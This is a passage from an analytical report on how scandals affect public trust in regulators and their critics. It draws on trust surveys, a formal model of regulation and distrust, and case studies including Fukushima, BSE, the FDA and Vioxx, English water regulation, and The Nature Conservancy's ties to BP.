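The wording of the question makes this plausible, because someone could think very little of her bank and still expect to get her money back through deposit insurance, which protects savers if a bank fails. The researchers suggest that such protections help explain why people who say they distrust banks rarely rush to withdraw their money.

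How much people trust others in general may also affect both kinds of trust. In the same survey, people who thought that most others could be trusted were 10 points more likely to trust their own bank completely. The analysis of the link between trust in DNB and trust in banks in general did not adjust for trust in other people, so the 9- and 10-point gaps may partly reflect a difference between trusting people and wary ones.

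There is evidence that general wariness lowers trust in central banks too. *The Cultural Origins of Institutional Trust* finds that people in parts of the euro area where trust in others is low also trust the ECB less. To test whether low social trust was a cause, the paper uses differences between regions that go back to historical literacy rates and political institutions. These existed long before the ECB, so trust in the ECB can't have caused them, but a region's history could also affect trust in the ECB in other ways.

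Comparing two of the Dutch analyses also suggests that much of the link between trust in DNB and trust in banks reflects lasting differences between people. Changes in one person's trust in banks and in DNB seem to be less closely related. The main analysis, which allows some households to be persistently more trusting than others, estimates the link at 0.47 for each step on the DNB scale. A second analysis, which covers only 2010, 2015 and 2018 and does not allow for such differences, estimates it at 1.26. The two analyses also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a hint.

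Van der Cruijsen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify cause and effect, and they recommend an experiment. The existing survey might still help because the average respondent took part four times. Researchers could check whether people who lost trust in banks one year lost trust in DNB the next, or the reverse.

### Trust in the European Central Bank

The ECB nearly fits the test for guilt by association proposed in the first section, because it dealt with banks constantly but did not yet supervise them. If the banks' troubles still reduced trust in the ECB, association is a likely reason.

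The main evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. Its question about the European Central Bank (ECB) is very general and doesn't measure whether people trust the bank to keep prices stable, which is its job. At first people trusted the ECB more than most national institutions. Around 60% of euro-area citizens trusted it at its early peak, and less than half did by 2024.

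In *Explaining EU citizens’ trust in the ECB in normal and crisis times* (2012), Ehrmann, Stracca and Soudan studied the fall in trust in the ECB up to spring 2010. They found that the factors that determined trust before the crisis could explain the fall fairly well, so the public may have been judging the ECB by the same standards as before. Trust fell because the economy deteriorated, trust in European institutions declined generally, and the public associated the ECB with the banks' severe problems.

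This supports the idea that distrust can spread by association, but that spread accounts for only part of the fall. Some of the fall was part of the general decline in trust in European institutions. The recession's effect is harder to classify. Banks helped to cause the recession, but people who lose their jobs may trust any public body less, whether or not they connect the loss with banks.

The ECB is also an imperfect test of guilt by association. It lent to struggling banks during the crisis, and some people may have disapproved of it for its own actions.

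In *Trust no more?*, Wälti (2011) similarly found that inflation, unemployment, trouble in the banking sector and rising interest rates on government debt all reduced net trust in the ECB. A one percent rise in these interest rates reduced trust by about nine percent. Governments pay more to borrow when investors doubt their finances, so people seem to have held the ECB partly responsible for the state of their country's budget, which it did not control.

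*Crisis and Citizens’ Trust in the European Central Bank* tracked trust in the bank across 12 euro countries from 1999 to 2012. Trust fell across the group, but further in the peripheral countries, and rising unemployment strongly drove the decline. *Trust Me! I am a European Central Banker* (2015) also found that economic conditions were crucial, and concluded that people are "boundedly rational" when deciding whether to trust the ECB, meaning they reason with limited information and attention.

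When a scandal coincides with a recession, a regulator's rating may fall furthest where unemployment is highest, even if the regulator did the same job everywhere. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the recession from distrust that spread from the industry. Scandals outside finance seldom cause a recession, so any spread of distrust from them should be easier to measure.

Knowing more about a central bank seems to protect trust in it. Ehrmann and colleagues found that people who knew more about the ECB trusted it more, and that this gap widened during the crisis. This fits the earlier prediction from the inclusion/exclusion model that a scandal should hurt an obscure agency more than a familiar one. In the Dutch survey, people who called themselves very knowledgeable about finance were 3 points more likely to have a lot of trust in DNB than people who said they weren't knowledgeable.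 The difference is small, and people who already trust an institution may take more interest in it.

### Why distrust can increase demand for regulation

Some people who distrust both business and government still want the government to control business more tightly. *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, presents a mathematical model to explain why. The paper came out in 2010, but its data predate the crisis.

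The model works as follows:

1. Families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Civic people don't harm others for profit or take bribes. The share of civic people is α.
2. Anyone may try to start a business, whose output is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An uncivic owner also harms society, for instance by polluting. The harm, e, is greater than 1, so it always exceeds what the business produces. People who don't start a business do routine work, which counts as 0.
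3. Society decides by vote whether people need an official's permission to start a business. The officials come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else, and they can't tell which applicants are civic.
4. Civic officials refuse everyone, because they fear the harm. Uncivic officials demand a bribe. Civic applicants refuse to pay, while uncivic ones pay if their output will exceed the bribe. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, so only uncivic owners with an output above 1/2 get permission.

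Without regulation, everyone starts a business. Average output is 1/2 and the total harm is (1 − α)e, so the net benefit to society is:

A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

This leaves out a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic owners to break ties. With regulation, a business opens only if an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens in (1 − α)² of cases, and if its output is above 1/2, which is true of half the applicants. These businesses produce 3/4 on average, so the net benefit is:

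R = (1 − α)² × 1/2 × (3/4 − e)

The table gives the results if the harm is 1.5, a value chosen here for illustration.

| Share of civic people | Net benefit without regulation | Net benefit with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.000 | −0.375 |
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.094 |
| 80% | 0.200 | −0.015 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.000 |

In the first row, every business owner and official is dishonest, and regulation still helps. Bribery keeps out the less productive half of the businesses, which reduces harm from 1.5 to 0.75 and output only from 0.5 to 0.375. The result is still worse than the 0 society would get if nobody could start a business. People therefore have reason to want even stricter control, though they know officials take bribes. With these numbers, regulation is the better choice whenever less than about 63% of the population is civic.

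The two situations also tend to last. Under regulation, uncivic people profit from paying and taking bribes, so families have a reason to raise uncivic children. Without regulation, civic people do slightly better, but only because of the small bonus. Aghion and colleagues report very similar results from another version of the model in which civic people gain by cooperating with each other.

### Evidence for the model

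Aghion and colleagues tested the model with several international surveys. Their main measure of distrust was the share of people in a country who said you can't be too careful in dealing with others. This is closer to general wariness than to distrust as defined in the first section.

Across as many as 57 countries, the more wary a country's people were, the more legal steps they had to complete to open a business. Wariness accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps, but only 11% of the variation in the strictness of employment law. The link between wariness and the number of steps remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and population, but it did not hold when they looked only at poor countries. Some formerly communist countries were exceptions, with high distrust but light regulation. The researchers argue that these countries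 had not yet settled into either of the model's two stable situations.

Comparisons between individuals come closer to measuring demand for regulation. People who had no confidence in major companies were about 0.2 points more supportive, on a 10-point scale, of the government taking more responsibility for providing for people. Having no confidence in civil servants did not significantly raise or lower that support.

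A 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries showed the paradox more directly. People who distrusted banks were 5.7 percentage points more likely to think that a planned economy might sometimes be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted the government were 3.2 points more likely to think so. But these figures come from separate analyses of each kind of distrust. If the same people tend to distrust both, distrust of banks could account for the whole 3.2 points.

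The model also implies that regulation affects trust. If a government suddenly lifts controls in a society with few civic people, corruption should rise and trust should fall further. Between about 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose about 12.5 points more in formerly communist countries than in the wealthier comparison countries. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose more, but neither difference was significant. Only one of the three results on trust therefore clearly confirms the model's prediction, although Aghion and colleagues say that the findings confirm all their predictions about the end of communism.

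### Did it happen after 2008?

After the crisis, people lost trust in banks and governments tightened the rules, which is consistent with the model. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a major reform of financial regulation, in 2010, and the European Union set up new supervisory authorities in 2011. These changes don't prove that the public demanded them, because legislators had their own reasons to prevent another crisis. The bank-scandal experiment described earlier is better evidence on public demand.

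The United States also provides a counterexample. According to *The economic crisis of 2008, trust in government, and generalized trust* (2014), the crisis damaged Americans' trust in both business and government. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that campaigned for lower taxes and a smaller state, blamed both big business and big government. Its supporters had the combination of beliefs the model describes, but wanted less government.

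A small change to the model can accommodate them. In the example above, regulation by corrupt officials improved the result from −1 to −0.375, a gain of 0.625. If people also expect to lose more than 0.625 from having a powerful government, for instance because it uses their taxes to bail out the firms it was meant to control, they should prefer no regulation, however little they trust business. The model doesn't include this loss because its corrupt officials take bribes from businesses but never give them public money.

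With the same numbers, the value of regulation depends on whether distrust spreads to the regulator. If business owners are dishonest, people who trust the officials expect them to keep every harmful business out. The result is then 0 instead of −1, so regulation is worth 1 to these people. It is worth 0.625 to people who think the officials are corrupt, and nothing or less to those who think the government will bail out the wrongdoers. On this reasoning, some distrust of the regulator weakens demand for regulation without eliminating it. Demand reverses only if people believe the regulator is helping the industry at the public's expense.

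This extension is a hypothesis, and the 2008 evidence doesn't test it. The model also describes habits that families pass on over generations, whereas the crisis changed opinions within months. Tea Party supporters may differ from the average citizen, so the movement's existence doesn't show whether most Americans who lost trust in the SEC or the Federal Reserve wanted stricter or looser rules.

### How trust recovers

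The available figures suggest that trust recovers slowly. In the United States, trust in financial institutions rose from 22% in 2008, when the crisis had already begun, to 28% in 2018, according to figures that van der Cruijsen and colleagues cite from other researchers. These figures cover financial firms, and trust in the agencies that regulate them may have changed differently.

The University of York's *Rebuilding Regulatory Trust, but How?* (2026) summarises an article by Bernardo Rangoni on what can repair trust in a regulatory system. He adapted ideas from management research and tested them on European financial regulation after the financial and eurozone crises. He concludes that three mechanisms together can be enough to repair trust:

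- public investigations that establish what went wrong
- reforms of rules and institutions that make a repeat less likely
- greater transparency, which lets regulators demonstrate that they deserve trust again

In 2009 a group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the French central bank, published a report for the European Commission on the failures of financial supervision. The EU then created new supervisory authorities and later moved the supervision of the largest banks to the ECB. Supervisors also began to publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how well individual banks would withstand a severe recession.

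The energy regulator experiment by Kappler and colleagues fits this account, since outsiders both diagnosed the failure and checked the repair.

Rangoni used process tracing, in which a researcher works out what steps a theory predicts and what evidence each should have left, then looks for that evidence in a particular case. This method can show that investigations, reforms and transparency came before the recovery and were connected with it in the way the theory predicts. He also chose a case where trust was unlikely to recover, because the crises were so severe. If the mechanisms could repair trust there, they may well work after smaller failures.

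But a single case in which all three mechanisms were present can't show how much each contributed, or whether two would have been enough. That would require comparisons, for example with a regulator that investigated and reformed but stayed secretive. Trust might also have recovered anyway. The studies of the ECB found that unemployment had a strong effect on trust, and Europe's economy was recovering during the same years. The recovery could have raised trust in regulators even if few citizens had heard of the reforms.

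The Dutch survey suggests that neither explanation is complete. By 2019 the Netherlands had both the European reforms and low unemployment, and people still trusted DNB less than they had before the crisis.

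## Surveys around industrial accidents and product scandals

Industrial accidents and product scandals seldom cause a recession, so surveys taken around them should show more clearly than those from 2008 whether distrust spreads to the regulator. But pollsters often start asking about a food ministry or a water regulator only after something has gone wrong, and without an earlier rating for comparison, their surveys can't show how much the scandal reduced trust.

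### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had not protected the plant against a tsunami that large, and the safety regulator had not made it do so. The regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

*Examining Public Trust in Risk‐Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster* (Nakayachi, 2015) compares surveys from before and after the accident. In 2008, 1,192 people rated their trust in the organisations that manage various hazards, and in 2012 another 1,138 people did the same. Trust fell in the organisations that deal with earthquakes and nuclear accidents. Trust in the organisations that manage many other hazards, especially those unrelated to the disaster, held steady or rose.

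Organisations unconnected with the disaster serve as a comparison, like the unrelated agency in the invented example. Many of them lost no trust, so the nuclear bodies' loss was not simply part of a general decline.

The result doesn't explain why they lost trust. They were responsible for limiting the damage, so people may have blamed them for their own part or grouped them with the power company. But it is evidence against a very broad form of guilt by association, in which every official body that manages a risk loses trust because one of them failed.

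Other surveys were gloomier. A Japanese government white paper concluded that trust in scientists had fallen overall after the earthquake, but Nakayachi argues that the survey behind it could not support that conclusion. *The improvised expert*, a study of a nuclear energy workshop in Fukushima, cites figures that the public relations firm Edelman published in 2012. They show dramatic falls in trust in government, business, the media and NGOs.

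Both accounts could be right. The inclusion/exclusion model predicts lower ratings for broad categories such as "scientists" and "government", but possibly higher ratings for an organisation that manages a single unrelated hazard, which would explain why some ratings rose.

In September 2012 the government replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside the economy ministry. The NRA didn't exist before the accident, so its ratings have no pre-accident baseline. The most recent ratings come from an online survey for the NRA's *令和７年度原子力施設等防災対策等委託費（原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析）事業報告書* (2026), an evaluation of its public communications. The survey asked 7,100 people aged 20 to 69 how far they could trust the NRA as a source of information about nuclear power.

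| Respondents | Can trust it | Neither | Cannot trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (7,100) | 38.1% | 46.5% | 15.4% |
| Had at least heard of the NRA (4,131) | 49.6% | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| Had not heard of it (2,969) | 22.1% | 59.7% | 18.1% |

In the bottom row, about 18% of the people who had never heard of the NRA said they couldn't trust it, a larger share than among people who had heard of it. They can hardly have known its record, so they presumably judged it by their opinion of the government or of nuclear power, just as Bless and Schwarz expected people to judge an unknown politician by their opinion of politicians.

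Respondents' written reasons also suggest guilt by association. Among people who did not trust the NRA, characteristic words were "government", "nuclear plant", "accident" and "lies", though the accident happened before the NRA existed. People who trusted it tended to write words such as "independent", "expert" and "knowledge". However, someone who wrote "accident" may have meant a future one that the NRA might fail to prevent.

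The evaluation recommends more publicity, on the grounds that awareness of the NRA has dropped from 70–80% just after its founding to about 50% and that greater awareness would raise trust. The evidence doesn't establish that awareness raises trust, since people who already trust public bodies may pay more attention to them. The sample also has nearly equal numbers from each of Japan's 47 prefectures, so it greatly over-represents the less populous ones.

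Publicity is hard for a regulator to get, even when it is confronting a company. In January 2026 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) met to discuss how Chubu Electric had understated the earthquake shaking that its Hamaoka nuclear plant might face. The recording was the NRA's most-watched video of that financial year, with 4,740 views.

JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 people in October 2024. JAERO is a foundation that informs the public about nuclear power in cooperation with the power companies. Asked whom they could trust as Japan decides whether to keep using nuclear power, 28.4% said they trusted the operators and 21.9% distrusted them. The figures were 15.3% and 32.2% for the national government, and 57.7% and 6.9% for nuclear experts. Thirteen years after the Fukushima accident, more respondents trusted the companies that run nuclear plants than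 the government that was supposed to control them. But respondents may have been judging the government on everything it does, and the question did not list the Nuclear Regulation Authority separately.

The question didn't cover anti-nuclear campaigners either. The nearest evidence on critics is Edelman's finding that trust in NGOs fell, but that category includes aid charities and many other groups that had never commented on reactors. *The improvised expert* describes the protests of the following year as the largest in Japan for half a century. Their size shows that many people agreed with the campaigners, but a majority could still have distrusted them.

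### BSE in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British herds in the 1980s because cattle ate feed made from the remains of other cattle. On 20 March 1996 the government announced a probable link with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder in humans.

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) both promoted and regulated farming. According to Times Higher Education's *MAFF hears what it wants to hear* (1996), the ministry knew by 1988 that it had a serious crisis and that BSE resembled brain diseases in other mammals. The Telegraph reported the official inquiry's conclusion that "a consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" had shaped what officials told people. Brian Dickinson, who worked on food safety at the ministry, admitted to the inquiry that he and his colleagues tended to make statements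 that were more reassuring than they ideally should have been.

If the ministry lost trust, it was therefore at least partly because people blamed it for its own conduct. They may also have thought the industry had captured it, since its double role gave them an obvious reason to think it put farmers first. In an article published in the months after the announcement, The Independent asked how vigorously the ministry had defended consumers' interests.

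Smith, Young and Gibson, in *How now, mad‐cow?*, happened to be surveying meat consumers in Central Scotland just before the news about mad cow disease broke. Within three days of the announcement, they questioned 50 of them again. The scare seemed to have reduced these consumers' trust in sources of information. Because the same people answered both times, differences between samples can't explain the change. But the sample was small and came from one region, and the second round came too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

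Three years later, there was still a good deal of distrust. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reports a MORI poll for the Cabinet Office in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. They trusted scientists more than ministers. Yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate, even though 54% were concerned about BSE. People had apparently resumed eating the industry's food without regaining trust in what the government said about it.

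That poll concerned government and ministers in general, so it doesn't isolate the agriculture ministry. There is also no comparable poll from before 1996, so the British may instead have been becoming more sceptical of all official judgements. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* reviews research from several disciplines that describes such a decline in deference. A later poll has the same weakness. It found, according to BBC News, that the public had little confidence in how governments of both parties had handled BSE, pollution and MMR, the childhood vaccine that some people wrongly linked to autism. The National Consumer Council, itself a critic of government, commissioned that poll, but MORI's results for the Cabinet Office were hardly more favourable.

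Times Higher Education's *BSE eroded faith in MPs* describes a survey of students by Neil Coulson of the University of Plymouth. The students wanted a source of information to be knowledgeable, responsible and free of vested interests, but they cared most about whether it had been right before. The government had insisted for almost ten years that beef was safe, so Coulson expected people to doubt whatever it said next. By the same standard, scientists and consumer groups who had questioned that reassurance should have gained trust. But the students were describing what makes a source trustworthy in principle, and after ten years people may not remember who gave the warning.

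In 2000 the government moved food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, which answered to health ministers rather than to the agriculture ministry. Like the NRA, it has no ratings from before the scandal that led to its creation. A high rating for the agency could show that trust had recovered only if pollsters had asked the same question about the ministry in the early 1990s.

### The US Food and Drug Administration, twice

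The FDA decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. It resisted the industry in one famous case and failed to in another, which allows an unusual comparison within a single regulator.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, though the company pressed her to approve it. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, and Congress gave the FDA stronger powers that year.

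Trust in the FDA very likely rose. People seldom see the harm that a regulator prevents, but in this case they could see it in other countries, and the FDA probably looked better by comparison with both the company and foreign regulators. However, a medal and a new law show only what politicians thought. To show that public trust rose, we would need ratings from before and after the story broke. We would also have to interpret them in the context of their time, when Americans trusted the federal government far more than they did in 2004.

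Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved the drug in 1999. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the agency was failing to protect the public. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, someone at the agency contacted the editors of *The Lancet* while the journal was reviewing Graham's research. Graham said this was an attempt to block the article.

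The polling firm Harris asked Americans a few months before the withdrawal, and again afterwards, how good a job the FDA was doing of ensuring that new drugs are safe and effective. These are the shares who rated it excellent or good, and only fair or poor.

| Harris poll | Excellent or good | Fair or poor |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, before the withdrawal (2,245 people) | 56% | 37% |
| May 2006 (2,371 people) | 36% | 58% |
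| June 2007 (nearly 2,500 people) | not reported | about 50% |

The 2004 figures come from Pharmacy Times' *FDA Receives High Marks* (2004), the 2006 figures from the trade magazine MM+M (2006), and the last from a blog post, PharmaGossip's *FDA* (2007). With samples of this size, a 20-point fall can't be due to chance.

Confidence did not fall immediately, or at least not obviously. Fox News reported an Associated Press poll from soon after the withdrawal in which just over eight in ten people were confident that prescription drugs were generally safe. Respondents also expressed confidence in the FDA, though for some it was limited. A decline appeared sooner in answers to a stricter question. In November 2004, 21% told Gallup that they had a great deal of confidence in the FDA to ensure that medicines were safe. FDAnews' *Public Losing Confidence in FDA Oversight of Drug Safety* reported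 that another firm found 14% early the next year. People seem to have moved from strong to moderate confidence first, a change that would not show up in a poll that only separates the confident from the unconfident.

Demand for regulation did not fall along with trust. Celinda Lake, whose firm ran the second of those polls, told BioWorld that "an overwhelming majority" wanted to increase the FDA's capacity for oversight or at least keep it at current levels. Her summary shows that few people wanted less oversight, but not that demand rose, because it combines people who wanted more with people who wanted no change.

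MM+M compares the FDA's 36% with another Harris poll, in which 61% said that drug companies were doing a good job of serving consumers. The two figures can't show whether people trusted the FDA less than the drug companies, because the questions differed. Someone with a middling opinion of the FDA could call its work "fair", which counted against it. The poll on companies apparently divided people into those who thought the companies were doing a good job and those who thought they were doing a bad one, so someone with a middling opinion might well have said "good".

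The public had complaints about the FDA besides Vioxx. HispanicAd, which gives more of the 2006 results, reports that 70% had a negative view of how well the FDA was getting innovative drugs to market quickly. The FDA was therefore being faulted for being too slow as well as too lax, even though faster approvals may let more dangerous drugs through. The poll also found that 80% were concerned about the FDA's ability to make independent decisions. That suggests perceived capture, but respondents could have been thinking of interference from politicians as well as companies. Harris's results also include no comparison agency, and the federal government's reputation suffered in these years for other reasons, including its response to Hurricane Katrina.

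The Vioxx polls, which have a proper baseline and show a large fall, fit the idea that the FDA lost public trust when it had not resisted the industry. It is also a reasonable reading of the history that the agency gained trust when it had resisted, but these polls can't test that.

Critics of the FDA were quick to use its poor ratings. Sidney Wolfe ran the health research group at Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that had criticised the agency for decades. In *Statement of Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D*, Wolfe (2006) took the Harris result as proof that the public had "caught on" to the agency's systemic problems. That may be true, but people can reach a critic's conclusion through the news without trusting the critic or knowing that he exists. Graham was both a critic and an insider, so a poll about "FDA scientists" would have mixed his reputation with that of the managers he accused.

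### Water companies in England

England sold its water companies to private investors in 1989. The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’* sets out the main complaints since then: the companies paid shareholders and ran up large debts while pipes and treatment works decayed and sewage spills rose sharply.

Four public bodies oversee the water companies. Ofwat controls what the companies may charge, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks that tap water is safe, and the Environment Agency and Natural England monitor the effects on nature. Critics blame these regulators for failing to act against the companies. The companies also took their own samples at wastewater treatment works and sent them to the regulator. *What is the Cunliffe Report?*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says this arrangement damaged public trust, especially in reports of sewage leaks.

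Few people in government would deny that trust in the water sector has collapsed, but most of the evidence is testimony about trust rather than a measurement of it. The Independent Water Commission, led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, received more than 50,000 responses, but people who write to a commission are usually angrier than people who don't. The consultancy Cavendish Consulting, which commissioned a YouGov survey on each large water company, writes of "deep-rooted distrust in the water sector", which may or may not include Ofwat, the regulator. To tell whether distrust spread from the companies to Ofwat, we would need ratings of both from before sewage became national news, and ratings of another regulator, such as the one for energy, over the same years.

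In July 2025 the commission recommended abolishing Ofwat, and the environment secretary, Steve Reed, agreed. Mitchell (2025), in *Water watchdog to be axed in ‘broken’ sector shake-up*, quotes him as saying that companies had fleeced the public under a "regulatory system that let them get away with it". Ministers have a motive to say this, since blaming Ofwat diverts blame from the governments that wrote its remit. If voters accept Reed's account, the announcement will lower trust in the regulator.

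A good deal has happened since:

- On 20 January 2026 the government published a white paper with plans for a single regulator to take over the water work of all four bodies. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* lists a dedicated supervisory team for each company and the power to inspect without notice among its main measures.
- In September the government said it would repeal limits on its ownership of shares in the large water companies, which are below 3% in every case. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) adds that ministers still intend to rely on private investment.
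- In November a parliamentary committee asked for the new regulatory framework to be in place by 2030. Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls for faster intervention in failing companies in preference to ever larger fines.
- Later that month a "Water Watchdog" opened. This is an independent body that advises and supports households and businesses, and is separate from the planned regulator, as BusinessGreen's *New Water Watchdog launches to hold poor-performing suppliers to account* (2026) describes.

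Ofwat was due to be abolished but was unlikely to close before 2027. In its response to the white paper, it listed eight open investigations and more than £95 million in commitments from three companies over wastewater. Its interim chief executive, Chris Walters, also welcomed the plan to replace it and said the new body would "rebuild trust".

River campaigners have gained influence. The white paper was a response to anger about the same things they had protested about. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the commission would also let environmental and customer groups challenge decisions on prices, which only the companies can do at present. But a government can adopt a campaign's demands because voters dislike sewage, even if those voters have no opinion of the campaigners.

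### What replacing a regulator can achieve

Japan created a new regulator after Fukushima, and Britain created one after BSE. England is creating one for water, and the United States broke up its offshore drilling agency after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. A new body can end a conflict of interest, such as the one in Britain's agriculture ministry. It also lets the public distinguish the current regulator from the one that failed.

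The Japanese survey suggests that this separation is hard to achieve. A replacement regulator starts out unknown, and people who don't know the Nuclear Regulation Authority seem to judge it by the government and the accident. People do recognize the old regulator's name, but after a disaster they associate it with what went wrong.

An agency's ratings can also recover without the agency being replaced, as the FDA's did. Harris found some improvement between 2006 and 2007, and Gallup later found much more. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the share of Americans in Gallup's polls who rated the FDA's work excellent or good rose from 38% in 2009 to 56% in 2014. The Harris and Gallup results don't form a single series, so it is a coincidence that the 56% matches an earlier Harris figure.

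In water, it also matters whose trust the new regulator is meant to win. AJ Bell's *Abolish water regulator Ofwat, landmark review in UK recommends* reports that Cunliffe wanted customers to trust that bills were fair and investors to trust that they would get a fair return. Gill and Haile, in *Water reform*, add the companies themselves. A decision to hold down bills might please customers but alarm investors and companies, so a survey of the public would measure only part of what the reform is meant to achieve.

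### Does trust in the regulator come first?

So far this section has assumed that people form a view of the regulator by thinking about the regulator. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, give a reason to doubt it. They used three sets of data on what the British public thought of genetically modified (GM) food, and compared two accounts of how trust fits in:

- In the causal chain account, people who trust the regulator conclude that GM food is fairly safe, and therefore accept it.
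- In the associationist account, people start with a general feeling for or against GM food. That feeling shapes their other answers, including whether they trust the regulator.

A simple correlation can't show whether trusting a regulator makes people think a product is safe or whether both beliefs reflect their general feeling about the product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a favourable feeling about GM food correlates at 0.7 with believing it safe and at 0.6 with trusting the regulator, and that nothing else connects the two beliefs. They will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A pollster who saw that figure might advise the government to build trust in the regulator to reduce worry, but this would fail because neither belief affects the other.

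The two accounts make different predictions. If the associationist account is right, trust and perceived safety should be unrelated among people who feel the same way about GM food. If the causal chain is right, trust affects acceptance only through perceived safety, so trust and acceptance should be unrelated among people who think GM food equally safe.

Poortinga and Pidgeon's results favoured the associationist account. Trust in regulation seemed to reflect how acceptable people found GM food rather than determine it, and feelings ("affect") accounted for much of the overlap between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance. Mallinson (2018), a later survey of a large, representative sample of British adults, is consistent with this. It found that emotional dislike and beliefs about the sanctity of food were the main reasons for rejecting GM food, while trust in institutions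 had only a minor influence. This weakens the case for the causal chain, but it doesn't show that feelings change trust.

A meltdown makes people more afraid of nuclear power. If their trust in the regulator simply follows that fear, its poll ratings will fall even if nobody has considered what its inspectors did, and will recover when the fear fades, whatever reforms the government has made. We would then be wrong to read the fall in this section's polls as a judgment of the regulator's work, or the recovery as a success for its replacement.

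Japan offers some support for this reading. JAERO found that support for keeping or expanding nuclear power rose between 2021 and 2023, and lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which disrupted energy supplies, among the events that may have moved opinion. Trust in nuclear experts, operators, the national government and local governments also tended to rise from 2020, then slipped in 2024 for all but the experts. The war was not evidence of how honest or competent any of these groups were. However, memory of the accident was also fading, which could have raised both support and trust. Some researchers now study the associationist direction directly. Zabirova, Matsunaga and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, surveyed 1,558 former residents of three towns near Fukushima Daiichi and examined whether accepting a local waste facility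 influences trust in what the authorities say about it.

The other cases fit less well. In the 1999 MORI poll, most people were confident in their food but did not trust the government to tell the truth about it. If feelings about food determined trust in its regulators, the two should have been closer. Similarly, in 2006 Americans had a fairly good opinion of drug companies but a poor one of the FDA. In the experiment with the Dutch financial regulator, news articles about its mistakes lowered ratings of its competence but not of its honesty. A general dislike of banks or derivatives would have been more likely to lower both.

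GM food may be a special case. It was new, few British people had knowingly eaten it, and they had little reason to know who regulated it or how well. Without other information, they would judge the regulator by their feelings about the food. With BSE they had more evidence to judge by, since ministers had told them for a decade that beef was safe. On this view, both accounts are partly right, and feelings matter most where the regulator is little known, as with the people who distrusted the NRA without ever having heard of it.

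Researchers could test whether changing feelings about a technology explain a fall in its regulator's rating by surveying the same people about both before and after an accident. If the rating also fell among people whose feelings about the technology had not changed, those feelings could not fully explain the drop.

If people trust whoever shares their feelings about a technology, as the associationist account holds, an accident should also raise trust in the technology's opponents, even those who had warned of a quite different danger. A critic who wants to keep the technology but regulate it better is in a more difficult position, because frightened people may think she is too close to the industry and people who still like the technology may think she is attacking it.

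## What happened to critics who had warned: case histories

Pollsters regularly ask about banks and sometimes about regulators, but seldom about a particular critic. At most, they usually ask a broad question about "NGOs" or "scientists", as they did after Fukushima. To find out how critics fared after a scandal, we have to rely on other signs, such as donations, memberships, appointments, official inquiries and whether an organisation survived. These signs are indirect, since a charity can lose most of its income when one funder leaves, even if the public's opinion of it hasn't changed.

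The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Many people warn about finance in any given year, and most of their warnings don't come true, but after a crash journalists look for the few who were right. Critics with industry ties tend to become famous when a scandal draws attention to the tie, so a charity that takes a company's money for thirty years without incident never becomes a case history.

Suppose that, among 100 critics with ties to an industry and 100 without, 10 in each group lose the public's trust and 10 gain it. If journalists write only about the 10 losers with ties and the 10 winners without, their readers will conclude that ties ruin critics, though the ties made no difference. Case histories can therefore show how a critic might lose trust, but not how often it happens.

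### The Nature Conservancy and BP

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for months. The Nature Conservancy, a large American charity that buys and protects land, had a long relationship with BP and was soon trying to shield oyster beds from the oil.

The Washington Post described that relationship in May, in an article that also appeared on CorpWatch as *US: Nature Conservancy faces potential backlash from ties with BP*. The Conservancy had accepted nearly $10 million in cash and land from BP and its affiliates, and given the company a seat on its International Leadership Council. A BP employee was an unpaid trustee in Alaska. The Conservancy and BP had also belonged to a coalition that lobbied Congress on climate change.

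The Conservancy had not hidden this, and its website listed BP as a council member, but some supporters had evidently not noticed. One, who had used the same website to call for a boycott of BP, told the Post that the relationship was "kind of disturbing".

The charity's leaders had reason to expect trouble, because in focus groups the charity ran in 2001, most members considered a partnership with BP inappropriate, and a minority saw money from such companies as equivalent to a payoff.

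Yet few supporters seem to have left. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Oil-Company Donations Raise Questions About Scandal and Charity* (2010), a Conservancy executive says that fewer than a dozen people had cancelled their memberships. The figure is the charity's own, from about three weeks after the Post's article, and unhappy members may simply have let their memberships lapse later.

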